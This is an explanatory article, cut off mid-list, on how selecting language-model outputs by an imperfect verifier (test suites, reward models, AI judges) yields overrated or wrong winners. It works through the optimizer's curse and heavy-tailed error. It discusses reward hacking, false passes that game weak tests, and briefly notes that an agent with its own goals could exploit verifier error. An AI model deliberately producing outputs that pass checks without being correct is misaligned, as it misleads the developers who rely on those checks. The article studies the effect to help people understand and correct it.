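# Regressional and extremal Goodhart effects: how selecting on an imperfect check produces gamed results without intent

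## How keeping the best-scoring output selects for the check's mistakes

A Goodhart effect is a failure that appears when someone uses an imperfect measure to choose among options. In artificial intelligence, it occurs wherever a developer has a model produce many outputs, scores each with an automatic check, and keeps the highest-scoring one. That output is usually better than a typical one, but it tends to be worse than its score suggests, because choosing by score favours both high quality and mistakes in the check that raise the score. This can happen even if nothing in the system aims to fool the check.

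Suppose a developer asks a coding model, a language model that writes programs, for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The developer runs each program through a fixed suite of tests and has the model write another until one passes. If every list in the tests happens to have an odd number of entries, a program that sorts the list and returns the middle entry will pass. But it will be wrong for most lists of even length, where the median is the average of the two middle entries. The model doesn't need to know about this gap in the tests. If it writes such a program now and then, the loop will keep it. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied this loop in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and ran the programs that passed the original tests through a much more thorough hidden suite.

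The generator is the model that writes candidate outputs, and the verifier is the check applied to them. Retry-until-pass means keeping the first output that passes, and a false pass is an incorrect output that passes. When the verifier gives a graded score, the usual procedure is best-of-N, which means drawing N outputs and keeping the one with the highest score. N is the attempt budget; in retry-until-pass, it is the maximum number of draws the developer allows. Besides test suites, common verifiers are reward models (neural networks trained on human ratings to predict how good people would find an answer) and AI judges (language models instructed to grade). Stroebl and colleagues use "verification" only for accept-or-reject checks and call graded ones "ranking", though they acknowledge that the boundary can be unclear.

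Neither procedure changes the generator. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) stress in *Whether or Where?* that best-of-N searches for the highest score, and that any harm comes from the size of the search, with "not a single weight updated".

A little notation helps. Write V for an output's true quality, meaning how good it is by the standard people care about, and U for the measured score. The verifier's error X is the difference, so that

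U = V + X.

Suppose an AI judge grades four drafts of a summary out of 100. Their true qualities are 60, 74, 70 and 80, and the judge's errors are +5, +12, −7 and −10. The errors average zero, so the judge is unbiased over the four drafts. The scores are 65, 86, 63 and 70, so the second draft wins. Its true quality is above the average of 71 but below the fourth draft's 80, and its score is 12 points too high.

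With a pass-or-fail verifier, V is 1 for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one, and U is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. X is +1 for a false pass, −1 for a correct program that fails, and 0 otherwise. Among programs that pass, X can only be 0 or +1, because every program with a negative error has failed and been discarded. If 20 of 100 drafts are correct and pass, and 4 of the 80 incorrect drafts also pass, the loop returns 24 programs. Correct programs rise from 20% of the drafts to 83% of what the loop returns, and false passes rise from 4% to 17%. Filtering therefore increases the share of false passes by the same factor as the share of correct programs, a little over four.

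X, the verifier's error, differs from one output to the next, but a test suite normally makes the same error each time it checks the same output. Writers on this subject often call X "noise", which can mislead anyone who pictures an unsteady instrument. If the suite runs a thousand times on the middle-entry program, the program passes every time, with an error of +1. Generating more outputs therefore doesn't average the errors away, as repeated weighing would on an unsteady scale. It continues the search until it produces an output that deserves to pass or one that the suite wrongly passes. An AI judge may be somewhat unsteady, since it can grade the same text differently on two readings, but it will also overrate some texts every time.

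### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

The name comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each tended to pick the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the measures the banks had picked were the worst affected. According to *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned blog post that reads as the economist Charles Goodhart's own account, this pattern led him to remark at a conference in Sydney that year that any observed statistical regularity tends to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The post calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation. It appears in Goodhart's paper *Problems of Monetary Management* (reprinted 1984), which dealt with Britain's unhappy experience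 of the monetary policy it had adopted in 1971.

The best-known wording of Goodhart's law came later. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about the auditing of British universities in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, trace this wording to Keith Hoskin and credit Strathern with popularizing it.

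In both settings, people respond to the target. According to the 2018 account, once authorities use a measure for control, the people they control usually gain an incentive to meet it. A program that returns the middle entry of a list has no incentives, so the law has to be extended somewhat to cover the retry loop.

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), divided Goodhart's law into at least four mechanisms, which *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) then set out more formally. The paper defines a Goodhart effect as one in which optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. In its basic model, a "regulator", meaning whoever does the choosing, sets a threshold and allows only those states of the world whose proxy value reaches it, which is the same rule the retry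 loop follows. MIRI's post announcing the paper, *New paper*, illustrates all four mechanisms using height as a proxy for basketball skill.

The examples above show regressional Goodhart, in which selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for the proxy's error. In the simplest model, the proxy equals the goal plus a normally distributed error, and states with a very high proxy value tend to have both a high goal value and a large error. In MIRI's basketball example, height helps, but the best player is only 6′3″, and a random seven-footer would probably not play as well.

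In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches cases where the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, reached 8′11″ because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. In one, someone has learned a simplified relationship that is about right in ordinary cases but wrong in extreme ones, as when a straight line fits only the middle of a curve. In the other, the relationship itself changes past some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low once the wind exceeds what it can measure. A test suite could fail in the same way on a problem far beyond the generator's ability. Passing may go with correctness among ordinary attempts at ordinary problems, but the rare program that passes after a thousand failures may be an oddity that the test writers didn't anticipate.

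Causal Goodhart requires someone to intervene, whereas the two mechanisms above need only selection. For example, someone might notice that tall people play basketball well and take up basketball to grow taller, but playing basketball does not increase height. A teacher who raises marks by altering the mark sheet intervenes on the metric itself, so the marks no longer measure anything.

Adversarial Goodhart is the mechanism in which an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's causes the collapse. For example, aspiring basketball professionals lie about their height. Manheim and Garrabrant add the possibly legendary story that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras.

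The regulator has a goal in all four mechanisms, but only the adversarial one requires someone else with a different goal. Regressional and extremal effects can arise when a developer keeps sampling from a fixed generator and selecting the outputs that score best on a fixed test suite. These effects do not rule out intent, because an agent with its own goals can work by increasing regressional error or steering towards the extreme region. A single false pass therefore looks the same whatever produced it. Whether the gaming observed in real models is intended is a separate, empirical question. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarises the literature as finding that the gap between proxy and quality is a property of the proxy and does not depend on the optimiser's intent. This is correct for the regressional and extremal mechanisms but too broad as a summary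 of all four, because the adversarial mechanism is defined by somebody's goals.

### Does the regressional effect deserve the name?

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post, objects that the link between height and ability doesn't collapse in the basketball example. If taller players are better on average all the way up the scale, then height was a decent but imperfect guide before anyone selected by it, and it is no worse a guide among the tallest. Neither Goodhart's sentence nor Strathern's describes such a case. The example shows only that people who can't measure something perfectly won't reliably pick the best, which is obvious without a law. The post favors reserving the name "Goodhart" for failures that exceed this unavoidable loss, because the name suggests something going unexpectedly wrong.

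Manheim replied under the post, mostly by pointing to the paper. It ties the regressional effect more closely to the observation called "tails come apart", which is that even when two quantities are strongly correlated, the most extreme case of one is seldom the most extreme case of the other. The objector had already granted that this is unintuitive enough to deserve a name. The paper also calls the regressional effect the most fundamental of the four because it affects every inexact metric. That shows the effect is universal, which the objector never denied.

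A better reply starts from the fact that correlation shrinks when one looks only at the top of a range, a technicality the post mentions and sets aside. If quality and error are both normally distributed and score and quality correlate at 0.9 overall, the correlation among the top 1% of scores is about 0.54. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that in this normal case the correlation approaches zero as selection tightens, though extremely slowly, and they call the result a very weak Goodhart's law. So a statistical regularity does collapse under pressure, as Goodhart described.

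But the correlation collapses without making anyone's decision worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi study the same normal case, allowing quality and error to be correlated, and find that if quality varies more than error, expected quality keeps rising without limit while the correlation fades. They call this "benign", and a developer who keeps taking the top scorer is still doing the right thing. Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* proposes a rival scheme that recasts Garrabrant's four types as mistaken beliefs about cause and effect. It also makes regret part of the definition, so a Goodhart failure occurs only if someone who learns the truth sees that they should have acted differently. By that standard, a regressional error that leaves the best choice unchanged is not a failure. The objection therefore seems right about choices, even though the name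 has stuck. It applies less to beliefs, because a developer who takes the top scorer and trusts its score is still wrong about how good the output is.

### Shortfall and downturn

Misjudging the winner's quality and selecting a worse winner are different harms. The shortfall is the selected output's measured score minus its true quality, which equals X for that output. A downturn is a fall in the selected output's true quality as the number of allowed attempts grows. The invented figures below show two verifiers that give identical average scores.

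| Attempt budget | Measured score of winner | True quality, verifier A | Shortfall, A | True quality, verifier B | Shortfall, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 16 | 70 | 62 | 8 | 60 | 10 |
| 256 | 85 | 68 | 17 | 54 | 31 |

With verifier A, the shortfall grows at every step, but there is no downturn. Anyone who takes the score of 85 at face value is badly misinformed, yet the best-scoring output from 256 attempts is still better than the one from 16. With verifier B, the extra 240 attempts make the output worse. A developer who sees only the scores cannot tell the two verifiers apart. Extra attempts cannot lower the highest score, so the shortfall must grow whenever true quality falls. But it also grows with verifier A, where there is no downturn, so a growing shortfall is not evidence of one.

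Other authors make a similar distinction under different names. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines a "proxy gap" as true reward minus proxy reward, which is the shortfall with its sign reversed, and reserves "reward hacking" for optimisation that raises the proxy while degrading the true reward. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it is harmful, but the precise definitions vary between papers. In the 2024 paper, "strong" means that score and quality become negatively correlated among the top scorers. Majka and El-Mhamdi use "strong" when expected quality sinks to its minimum, and "weak" when it stays below some level short of its maximum. Their definition of "weak" covers both a plateau, where quality doesn't fall, and a slide back to the average, where it does.

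### Tails and independence

Whether a verifier behaves like A or B depends on the distribution of X, particularly its upper end. Gui and colleagues point out that the winner of 64 draws comes from the top 1% of scores about half the time. A defect confined to that 1% can therefore determine which output is selected while barely changing the verifier's average accuracy.

A distribution is light-tailed if extreme values die off at least exponentially fast, and heavy-tailed if they die off more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, who also write U = V + X, state the criterion this way: X is heavy-tailed if, for every t > 0,

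e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞.

The factor e^(tx) grows exponentially with x. If the probability of an error above x shrank exponentially, the product of the two would stay finite for a small enough positive t. A heavy tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so the product grows without limit for every positive t, however small.

Heavy-tailed errors reach extreme values far more often than light-tailed ones. An error that follows a heavy-tailed power law, with a 1/x² chance of exceeding x, exceeds 5 with probability 4% and 10 with probability 1%. For an exponential error with mean 1, the probabilities are 0.7% and 0.005%. For a standard normal error, they are about 3 in 10 million and less than 1 in 10²³. Kwa and colleagues cite the known result that when the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, the most likely reason is that one of them is extreme, not that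 both are fairly large. If the error X is heavy-tailed and the quality V is not, a very high score U = V + X is mostly error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), which reviews this work, therefore says the error's tail matters relative to the tail of quality.

Strictly, a score with a fixed maximum cannot be heavy-tailed. But Kwa and colleagues count a distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed curve fits it well over its range. A pass-or-fail verdict has practically no tail, because X can only be −1, 0 or +1.

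The other property is independence. Error is independent of quality if the distribution of X is the same at every value of V, so that knowing how good an output is doesn't help predict how the verifier will misjudge it. This is a stronger condition than zero correlation. A judge could be right on average about both good and bad answers but far more erratic about the bad ones, and its errors would then be uncorrelated with quality but not independent of it. The errors of an imperfect pass-or-fail check can't be independent of quality, since it can only score a correct program too low and an incorrect one too high. Much of the theory still assumes independence because it makes the mathematics tractable, though Kwa and colleagues concede that the assumption "seems to be violated in practice".

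Four accounts of the damage rest on different assumptions about the check's error. If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, the winner's score overstates its quality by a predictable amount, and more attempts keep improving the result or, at worst, stop improving it. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of quality but has a much heavier tail, increasingly strong selection on the score eventually yields outputs no better on average than unselected ones. Gui and colleagues show that if errors vary most on bad outputs, the winner can be worse than a random draw even when every error is normally distributed. For checks that only pass or fail, Stroebl and colleagues argue that retrying cannot lower a verifier's chance of accepting a wrong answer, so false passes limit accuracy however many attempts are made.

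## The view that selection costs a predictable discount

According to the mildest account, the winner's score is too high by an amount a developer can estimate, and keeping the winner is still the right choice. This account starts from regression to the mean, which means that cases picked for an extreme measurement usually give a less extreme one when measured again.

Suppose an AI judge grades 1,000 essays, and a second judge, equally accurate but with unrelated errors, regrades the top ten. The second grades will usually be lower, because most of the ten came top through a mixture of real quality and errors in their favour, and the second judge's errors won't tend to favour the same essays. But the ten will usually still score well above the average essay, losing only part of their lead.

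### The winner's curse

Economists know a version of this effect from auctions. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, traces the idea to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three Atlantic Richfield engineers who tried to explain in 1971 why oil companies had earned so little from drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. Each company's experts estimate how much a tract is worth. Even if the estimates are right on average, the company with the highest one tends to bid the most, so the winner has probably overestimated. The engineers argued that winning against 50 rivals should worry a bidder more than winning against two or three. *On Competitive Bidding* later derived their hypothesis from a formal model and found that it holds more generally.

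Thaler also reports an experiment in which Max Bazerman and William Samuelson ran 48 auctions among business students. Each prize was a jar of coins or other small objects worth $8. The students' average guess was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. The selected estimate can therefore be too high even when the estimates are too low on average. Similarly, an AI judge that scores most outputs too low may still overrate the one it ranks first.

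Thaler distinguishes two forms of the winner's curse. In one, the winner pays more than the prize is worth. In the milder form, the prize is worth less than the winner expected, but the winner may still make a profit. One study of the Gulf leases found an average loss of $192,128 per lease. Another, using different assumptions about prices and interest, found that the companies made money, but that 12 of 18 frequent bidders would have earned more by bidding less.

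Best-of-N resembles the milder form, because a developer pays nothing extra for an overrated output. The developer also benefits because AI outputs differ in quality, so the highest score reflects quality as well as error. In Thaler's account, a tract is worth the same to every bidder, so the highest estimate can differ from the others only by its error.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the same thing happens without an auction, whenever someone estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. The winning option's score is too high on average even if the scores are unbiased, meaning that each option's score would equal its true quality on average if the verifier's errors were redrawn many times.

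Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a proof that takes two inequalities. Let w be the option with the highest score and j the option that is truly best. Then

U_w − V_w ≥ U_w − V_j ≥ U_j − V_j.

The first step holds because V_j ≥ V_w, and the second because U_w ≥ U_j. If we hold the true qualities fixed and average over the errors, the right-hand side averages zero, because the scores are unbiased and the true qualities alone determine which option is j. The left-hand side is the winner's shortfall, so the average shortfall can't be negative. It is positive whenever a worse option has some chance of coming first.

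The proof holds even if the errors aren't normally distributed, differ in size, or depend on one another, but it requires unbiased scores, which an imperfect pass-or-fail check can't provide.

The size of the shortfall depends on how many options there are and how much they differ. If all the options are equally good and the errors are independent and normal, Smith and Winkler find that the average shortfall is 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. Real differences between the options reduce the shortfall because the best option is then chosen more often. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their original figures for this case, which were too small because of a simulation error. With three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the best option is chosen 73% of the time and the shortfall is 0.54, not 0.22 as first published. At a spacing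 of two standard deviations, the best option is chosen 92% of the time and the shortfall is 0.21.

The shortfall is also smaller when the options share some of their error, because selection acts only on the part that differs between them. If an AI judge overrates every answer to a question by five points, all the scores are wrong, but the same answer still wins.

In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman considers someone who picks the better-looking option in many decisions and then averages the estimates for the chosen options. That average will be too high. A developer who runs best-of-N on every benchmark problem and reports the mean winning score makes the same mistake. Only the forecast of how well the decisions will turn out is wrong. The decisions themselves may be the best available, and Gelman writes that the curse is "not that the optimizer is making bad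 decisions".

### How large the discount is when everything is normal

Suppose that quality V and error X are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, so that an average output has quality zero. We want the expected quality of an output whose score is u. To find it, look for a number b that makes V − bU uncorrelated with U. Since V and X are independent, the covariance of V and U is just Var(V), and

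Cov(V − bU, U) = Var(V) − b · (Var(V) + Var(X)).

This is zero when b = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)). For jointly normal variables, zero correlation implies independence, so knowing the score doesn't change the expected value of V − bU, which stays at zero. Therefore

E[V | U = u] = u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

If the average quality is μ instead of zero, the same factor b applies to the distance from μ, so the expected quality is μ + b(u − μ).

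If both variances are 1, then b is one half, and scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 10 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, the highest of 100 averages 2.51, and the highest of 1,000 averages 3.24. Multiplying these averages by 1.41 gives the winner's expected score, and half of that is the winner's expected quality.

| Attempt budget | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Shortfall | True quality with an error-free check |
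|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

On average, half of the winning score is error. That error more than doubles between 10 draws and 1,000, but so does the winner's quality. With the noisy check, the gain in quality is about 29% smaller than with an error-free check, whatever the number of draws. A developer can make up the difference with more draws, since about 42 with the noisy check yield the same expected quality as 10 with a perfect one.

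Selection still helps when the check is much worse. If the error variance is 4 instead of 1, the winner of 100 draws has an expected quality of 1.12, which is better than about 87% of all outputs. Its expected score is 5.61, four-fifths of which is error. With a far better check, whose error variance is 0.25, the winner's expected quality is 2.24 but its expected score is only 2.80, so a high winning score can be a sign of a bad check.

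The returns diminish. The first 10 draws raise quality by 1.09, the next 90 by 0.68 and the next 900 by 0.52, because the expected maximum of N standard normal draws grows about as fast as √(2 ln N). Gui and colleagues prove that when outputs are either right or wrong and the check gives them a graded score with normal error, the chance of selecting a wrong output falls to zero as N grows, but more slowly than any negative power of N. They recommend pursuing these gains only when generating samples takes few resources.

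### Correcting the forecast and correcting the choice

The developer can also use the factor b to correct the scores, a method statisticians call shrinkage. The forecast keeps only a fraction b of each score's distance from the average. In the example with equal variances, a winning score of 3.55 becomes a forecast of 1.77, which is right on average.

Even an unbiased score needs correcting. The raw score is right on average over outputs with the same true quality, but a developer sees scores, not qualities, and so needs an estimate that is right on average over outputs with the same raw score. The shrunken score is such an estimate. It also remains accurate on average after selection. If a forecast equals the expected quality given all the scores, choosing an output because of those scores can't make the forecast too high on average.

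When b is the same for every output, shrinkage doesn't change which output is selected, because it pulls all the scores towards the same average in the same proportion and so preserves their order.

Discounting the scores can change which output is chosen if the verifier is more reliable on some outputs than on others. Suppose quality has a mean of 50 and a variance of 100, and an AI judge's scores have an error variance of 25 for short answers and 300 for long ones. A long answer scores 80 and a short one scores 65. For the long answer, b is 100/(100 + 300) = 0.25, so its expected quality is 50 + 0.25 × 30 = 57.5. For the short answer, b is 100/(100 + 25) = 0.8, so its expected quality is 50 + 0.8 × 15 = 62. The short answer is the better choice despite its lower score. Choosing the highest raw score would favour the kind of answer that the judge grades least reliably.

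Smith and Winkler's general remedy covers both cases. It uses Bayes' rule to combine the estimates with a prior distribution for the true values and a description of how accurate the estimates are, then ranks the options by the resulting expected values. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a forum post, calls this solution "rather straightforward". Ben-Haim asks where the probability distributions are supposed to come from. He prefers to set a minimum acceptable value and pick the option that can tolerate the largest error and still reach it. With a minimum of 50, that rule also selects the short answer, which is three standard deviations of its error above the minimum, compared with 1.7 for the long answer. If the minimum is 62, the rule selects the long answer.

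Ben-Haim's difficulty is real for a one-off business decision, but it seems less serious for a developer who can have experts grade a few hundred outputs and see how quality varies with score. However, few of those outputs will score as high as the highest-scoring of 1,000 draws, so the developer has to assume that the same linear trend continues beyond the graded sample.

Even a well-estimated correction is accurate only on average. *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups* (2025) points out that shrinkage estimates have close to zero bias across a set of groups, but not for any particular group. An output with true quality 2 will score 2 on average, but its shrunken score will average only 1, so the correction underestimates outputs that are truly exceptional. Andrews (2019) instead develops estimates and confidence intervals designed to be valid for whichever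 option has won. However, *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups* notes that one procedure with an exact guarantee of this kind produces unreasonably wide intervals.

### Why a fading correlation does no harm here

Majka and El-Mhamdi found that quality can keep rising while its correlation with the score weakens, as happens in the example with equal variances. Over all outputs, the correlation is 0.71 and the average quality is zero. Among the top 10% by score, the correlation drops to 0.38, but the average quality rises to 1.24. Among the top 1%, the figures are 0.30 and 1.88, and among the top 0.01%, they are 0.22 and 2.80.

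Among outputs with the same score, quality has a standard deviation of about 0.71, whatever that score is. In the top 1%, the scores are close together, with a standard deviation of only 0.44, so they explain little of the variation in quality and the correlation is low. An extra point of score still adds half a point of expected quality, just as it does lower down. For a developer choosing among 1,000 outputs, the difference between ranking first and third therefore matters little, but the difference between first and five-hundredth matters a great deal.

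Gui and colleagues prove a result that makes the connection exact. If the error is normal and independent of quality, then whatever the distribution of quality within a fixed range, expected quality rises with the score at a rate of

Var(V | U = u) / Var(X).

The numerator is the variation in quality that remains once the score is known. This same variation weakens the correlation, and as long as any of it remains, a higher score means higher expected quality.

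### How far the guarantee extends

This view doesn't require normal error, only that a higher score makes an output more likely to be good. Suppose 20% of outputs are good, with quality 1, and the rest are bad, with quality 0. A good output needs an error of u − 1 to reach a score of u, and a bad one needs an error of u. If the error is standard normal, the smaller error is e^(u − 0.5) times as likely as the larger one. At a score of 3, this factor is about 12, and the chance that the output is good rises from 20% to 75%. At a score of 5, the factor is about 90, and the chance is 96%.

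If the error follows a Laplace distribution of scale 1 instead of a normal one, its density falls off exponentially on both sides of zero. Once the score passes 1, the smaller error is e times (about 2.7 times) as likely as the larger one, however high the score goes. The chance that the output is good therefore levels off at 40%, after which more attempts neither help nor hurt.

Both distributions are log-concave, meaning the logarithm of the density never curves upwards. This condition ensures that the factor in the example never falls as the score rises. Gui and colleagues prove that with independent, log-concave error, expected quality never falls as the score rises, and the expected quality of the best-of-N winner never falls as N grows. Their proof assumes that quality is bounded above and below but otherwise allows it any distribution. In simulations with up to 512 draws, they found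 no downturn in quality under normal error and no statistically supported downturn under Laplace error.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate the average quality at the plateau when quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential. Among the top scorers, the correlation between score and quality is exactly zero. A random output has an average quality of 0.50. The top scorers average 0.90 if the error averages a tenth of the quality range, which is most of the possible improvement, but only 0.58 if the error averages the whole range.

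Light tails alone don't guarantee that expected quality never falls as scores rise. Gui and colleagues also show that for every error density that isn't log-concave, there is some mixture of two quality levels for which expected quality falls over part of the range of scores. Suppose half of all outputs are good and half bad, again with qualities 1 and 0. The verifier's error is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5, except that a random 5% of outputs also get a 5-point bonus for a quirk unrelated to quality. This error is light-tailed and independent of quality, but its density has two humps, so it isn't log-concave. An output that scores 1.5 is good 98% of the time, while one that scores 5 is good only 12% of the time, because bad outputs with the bonus usually score about 5 and good ones about 6.

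As a result, more draws can make best-of-N worse. With 5 draws, the winner is good about 82% of the time. With 20, there is often exactly one output with the bonus, which wins whether it is good or bad, and the figure drops to about 73%. With 100, there are usually several such outputs, the good ones among them tend to win, and the figure rises to about 87%. Because the tail is light, extra draws do eventually help, but a developer who stops at 20 does worse than one who stops at 5.

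If quality has no upper limit, the guarantee can be stronger. Kwa and colleagues consider a developer who keeps only outputs that score above a threshold. They assume that the error X is independent of quality and that its tail is lighter than any exponential, meaning that P(X > x + 1) / P(X > x) goes to zero as x grows. Normally distributed error meets this condition, but exponentially distributed error doesn't. They prove that the average quality of the kept outputs grows without limit as the threshold rises.

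For any quality level c, the proof compares outputs below c with outputs above c + 1. To reach the threshold, an output below c needs an error at least one point larger than an output above c + 1 does. As the threshold rises, errors that large become vanishingly rare relative to errors one point smaller, so almost none of the outputs kept are below c. Because this holds for every c, the average quality of the outputs kept must eventually pass any level. Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-N with up to 65,536 draws, and the winner's quality kept rising throughout when the error was normally distributed.

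Unbiased scores are enough to make the winner's score too high on average. This view also holds that quality keeps rising with more attempts, or at least does not fall. For that to be true, the error must also be independent of quality and have a light tail, with no second hump of the kind described above.

Selection can fail even when scores are unbiased if the verifier's error depends on quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality is standard normal. The verifier scores an output perfectly unless its quality is within one point of average, in which case the verifier adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The scores are unbiased at every level of quality and no error is heavy-tailed, but the very highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre outputs. As selection tightens, the average quality of the selected outputs falls back to zero, the same as for a random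 draw. A sufficiently heavy-tailed error can have the same result even when independent of quality.

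## The view that heavy-tailed error can erase the whole gain

An output can get a very high score because it is very good or because the check greatly overrates it. How well a top score indicates quality depends on which explanation is likelier. A higher score makes high quality more probable if large errors become rare quickly enough as their size increases. If they become rare too slowly, extremely high scores stop indicating high quality, which is called tail divergence. The top-scoring output from an enormous number of draws may then be no better, on average, than one picked at random.

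### One big error or two moderate ones

If two strangers have a combined height of 13 feet, both are probably very tall, but if they have a combined wealth of $10 billion, one of them probably owns nearly all of it. This is because heights are light-tailed and fortunes are heavy-tailed. When a sum of heavy-tailed values is very large, most of it tends to come from one extreme value, which probabilists call the principle of the single big jump.

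Suppose two independent quantities each exceed x with probability 1/x³. Their sum can reach 20 because both are at least 10, which has a chance of one in a million, or because one alone is at least 20, which has a chance of about one in 4,000. If both quantities are instead exponential with mean 1, the second case is only about twice as likely as the first. If both are standard normal, the first case is about 10⁴² times as likely as the second.

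A measured score is also a sum, U = V + X, where V is quality and X is error. If quality has a fixed maximum, as it does when an output is either right or wrong, only an extreme error can produce an extreme score. Such a score is evidence that the output was good only if good outputs were noticeably more likely than bad ones to reach it.

### The odds that a high-scoring output is correct

Suppose an output is correct (V = 1) with probability 0.3 and otherwise wrong (V = 0), and that the error X is independent of V. To score s, a correct output needs an error of s − 1, while a wrong one needs an error of s. If p is the density of the error, Bayes' rule gives

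odds of being correct = (0.3 / 0.7) × p(s − 1) / p(s).

The first factor is the odds before anyone looks at the score. The second is how much more common the smaller error is than the larger one. The table gives the resulting probability for three kinds of error: normal with standard deviation 1, Laplace with scale 1, and one with density proportional to 1/x⁴ at these scores.

| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Fourth-power error |
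|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84% | 54% | 68% |
| 5 | 97% | 54% | 51% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 54% | 40% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 54% | 32% |

In the first two columns, as in the earlier example with 20% good outputs, higher scores keep strengthening the evidence under normal error but not under Laplace error. With the fourth-power density, an error of 4 is 2.4 times as likely as one of 5, but an error of 49 is only 1.08 times as likely as one of 50. A score of 50 therefore provides hardly any evidence, and the probability falls almost to the original 30%.

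At a score of 3, the check with fourth-power error is more informative than the one with Laplace error. A developer who compared the two only on ordinary outputs might well prefer the check with fourth-power error, even though it fails at the extremes.

### Three possible limits

Gui and colleagues generalise this example by looking at how steeply the error's density falls. They define

ψ(x) = −p′(x) / p(x),

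which is the proportional rate at which the density falls at x. For an output that is either right or wrong, the logarithm of the odds of being correct rises by the integral of ψ from s − 1 to s. At a score of 5, this is 4.5 for the normal error, 1 for the Laplace error and 0.89 for the fourth-power error. At a score of 50, it is 49.5, 1 and 0.08.

Their theorem covers any quality that stays within a fixed range, not just right and wrong. It assumes that the error is independent of quality and that ψ(x) approaches some limit λ as x grows. The expected quality of an output with an extremely high score then approaches

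E[V e^(λV)] / E[e^(λV)],

which is the average quality after weighting each output by e^(λV). There are three cases.

- If λ is infinite, as with normal error, the weighting leaves only the best outputs, and quality approaches its maximum.
- If λ is positive but finite, as with Laplace error, good outputs get extra weight but bad ones keep some. Quality levels off between the average and the maximum.
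- If λ is zero, as with power-law and log-normal errors, every output gets the same weight. Quality returns to the average of unselected outputs.

With Laplace error, a more accurate check permanently improves the result. Because λ is 1 divided by the scale, the plateau in the example is 76% for a scale of 0.5, 54% for a scale of 1 and 41% for a scale of 2. With a power-law error, the limit is 30% whatever the scale, so a more accurate check only delays the damage. Halving every error in the fourth-power example makes very large errors eight times rarer, so it takes about eight times as many draws to do the same damage.

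### What happens to best-of-N

To track how often the winner is correct as the number of attempts grows, we also need to know how common small errors are. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom is convenient because it is bell-shaped in the middle and its density far from zero falls as the inverse fourth power of the distance. With this error, a single draw is correct 30% of the time. The best-scoring of 10 draws is correct about 53% of the time, the best of 100 about 46%, the best of 1,000 about 38%, and the best of 10,000 about a third. The typical winning score rises from about 2.5 with 10 draws to about 12 with 1,000.

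The best budget can therefore be small. Gui and colleagues calculated it for a generator that is right half the time, using Student's t errors with different tails. With one degree of freedom, the heaviest tail they tried, the best budget is 5 draws. With three it is 11, and with five it is between 22 and 24. These figures were the same whether the scale of the error was one or three times the quality gap between a wrong and a right output. In that range, the heaviness of the tail mainly determines how many draws it takes for quality to peak, while the size of the error mainly determines how high the peak is.

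When the error has a lighter power-law tail, it takes more draws before quality falls, so an experiment with too few draws can miss the decline. In simulations with up to 512 draws, Gui and colleagues found clear downturns in quality for errors with 2.5, 3, 4 and 6 degrees of freedom, even when score and quality had a correlation of 0.95. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality rose throughout. It must eventually fall in that case too, according to the theorem, but only beyond 512 draws.

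Even a very rare heavy-tailed component is enough to bring quality back to the average. Suppose a check has normal error on all but one output in a million, and power-law error on that one. With 1,000 draws, the chance that any of them is affected is at most 0.1%, so the winner's accuracy can change by at most 0.1 percentage points. A developer who tested budgets up to 1,000 draws would see steady improvement. But with enough draws, the rare component supplies nearly all the top scores, and accuracy returns to 30%. Gui and colleagues prove that no test up to a finite budget can rule out a later fall. That seems a good reason not to extrapolate from a rising curve, though it doesn't imply a fall at budgets the developer has already tested.

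### When quality has no maximum

Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result without requiring quality to stay within a fixed range. They consider a developer who keeps only outputs that score at least t, and they assume that error and quality are independent. Their Theorem 5 has three further conditions:

1. Quality has a finite mean.
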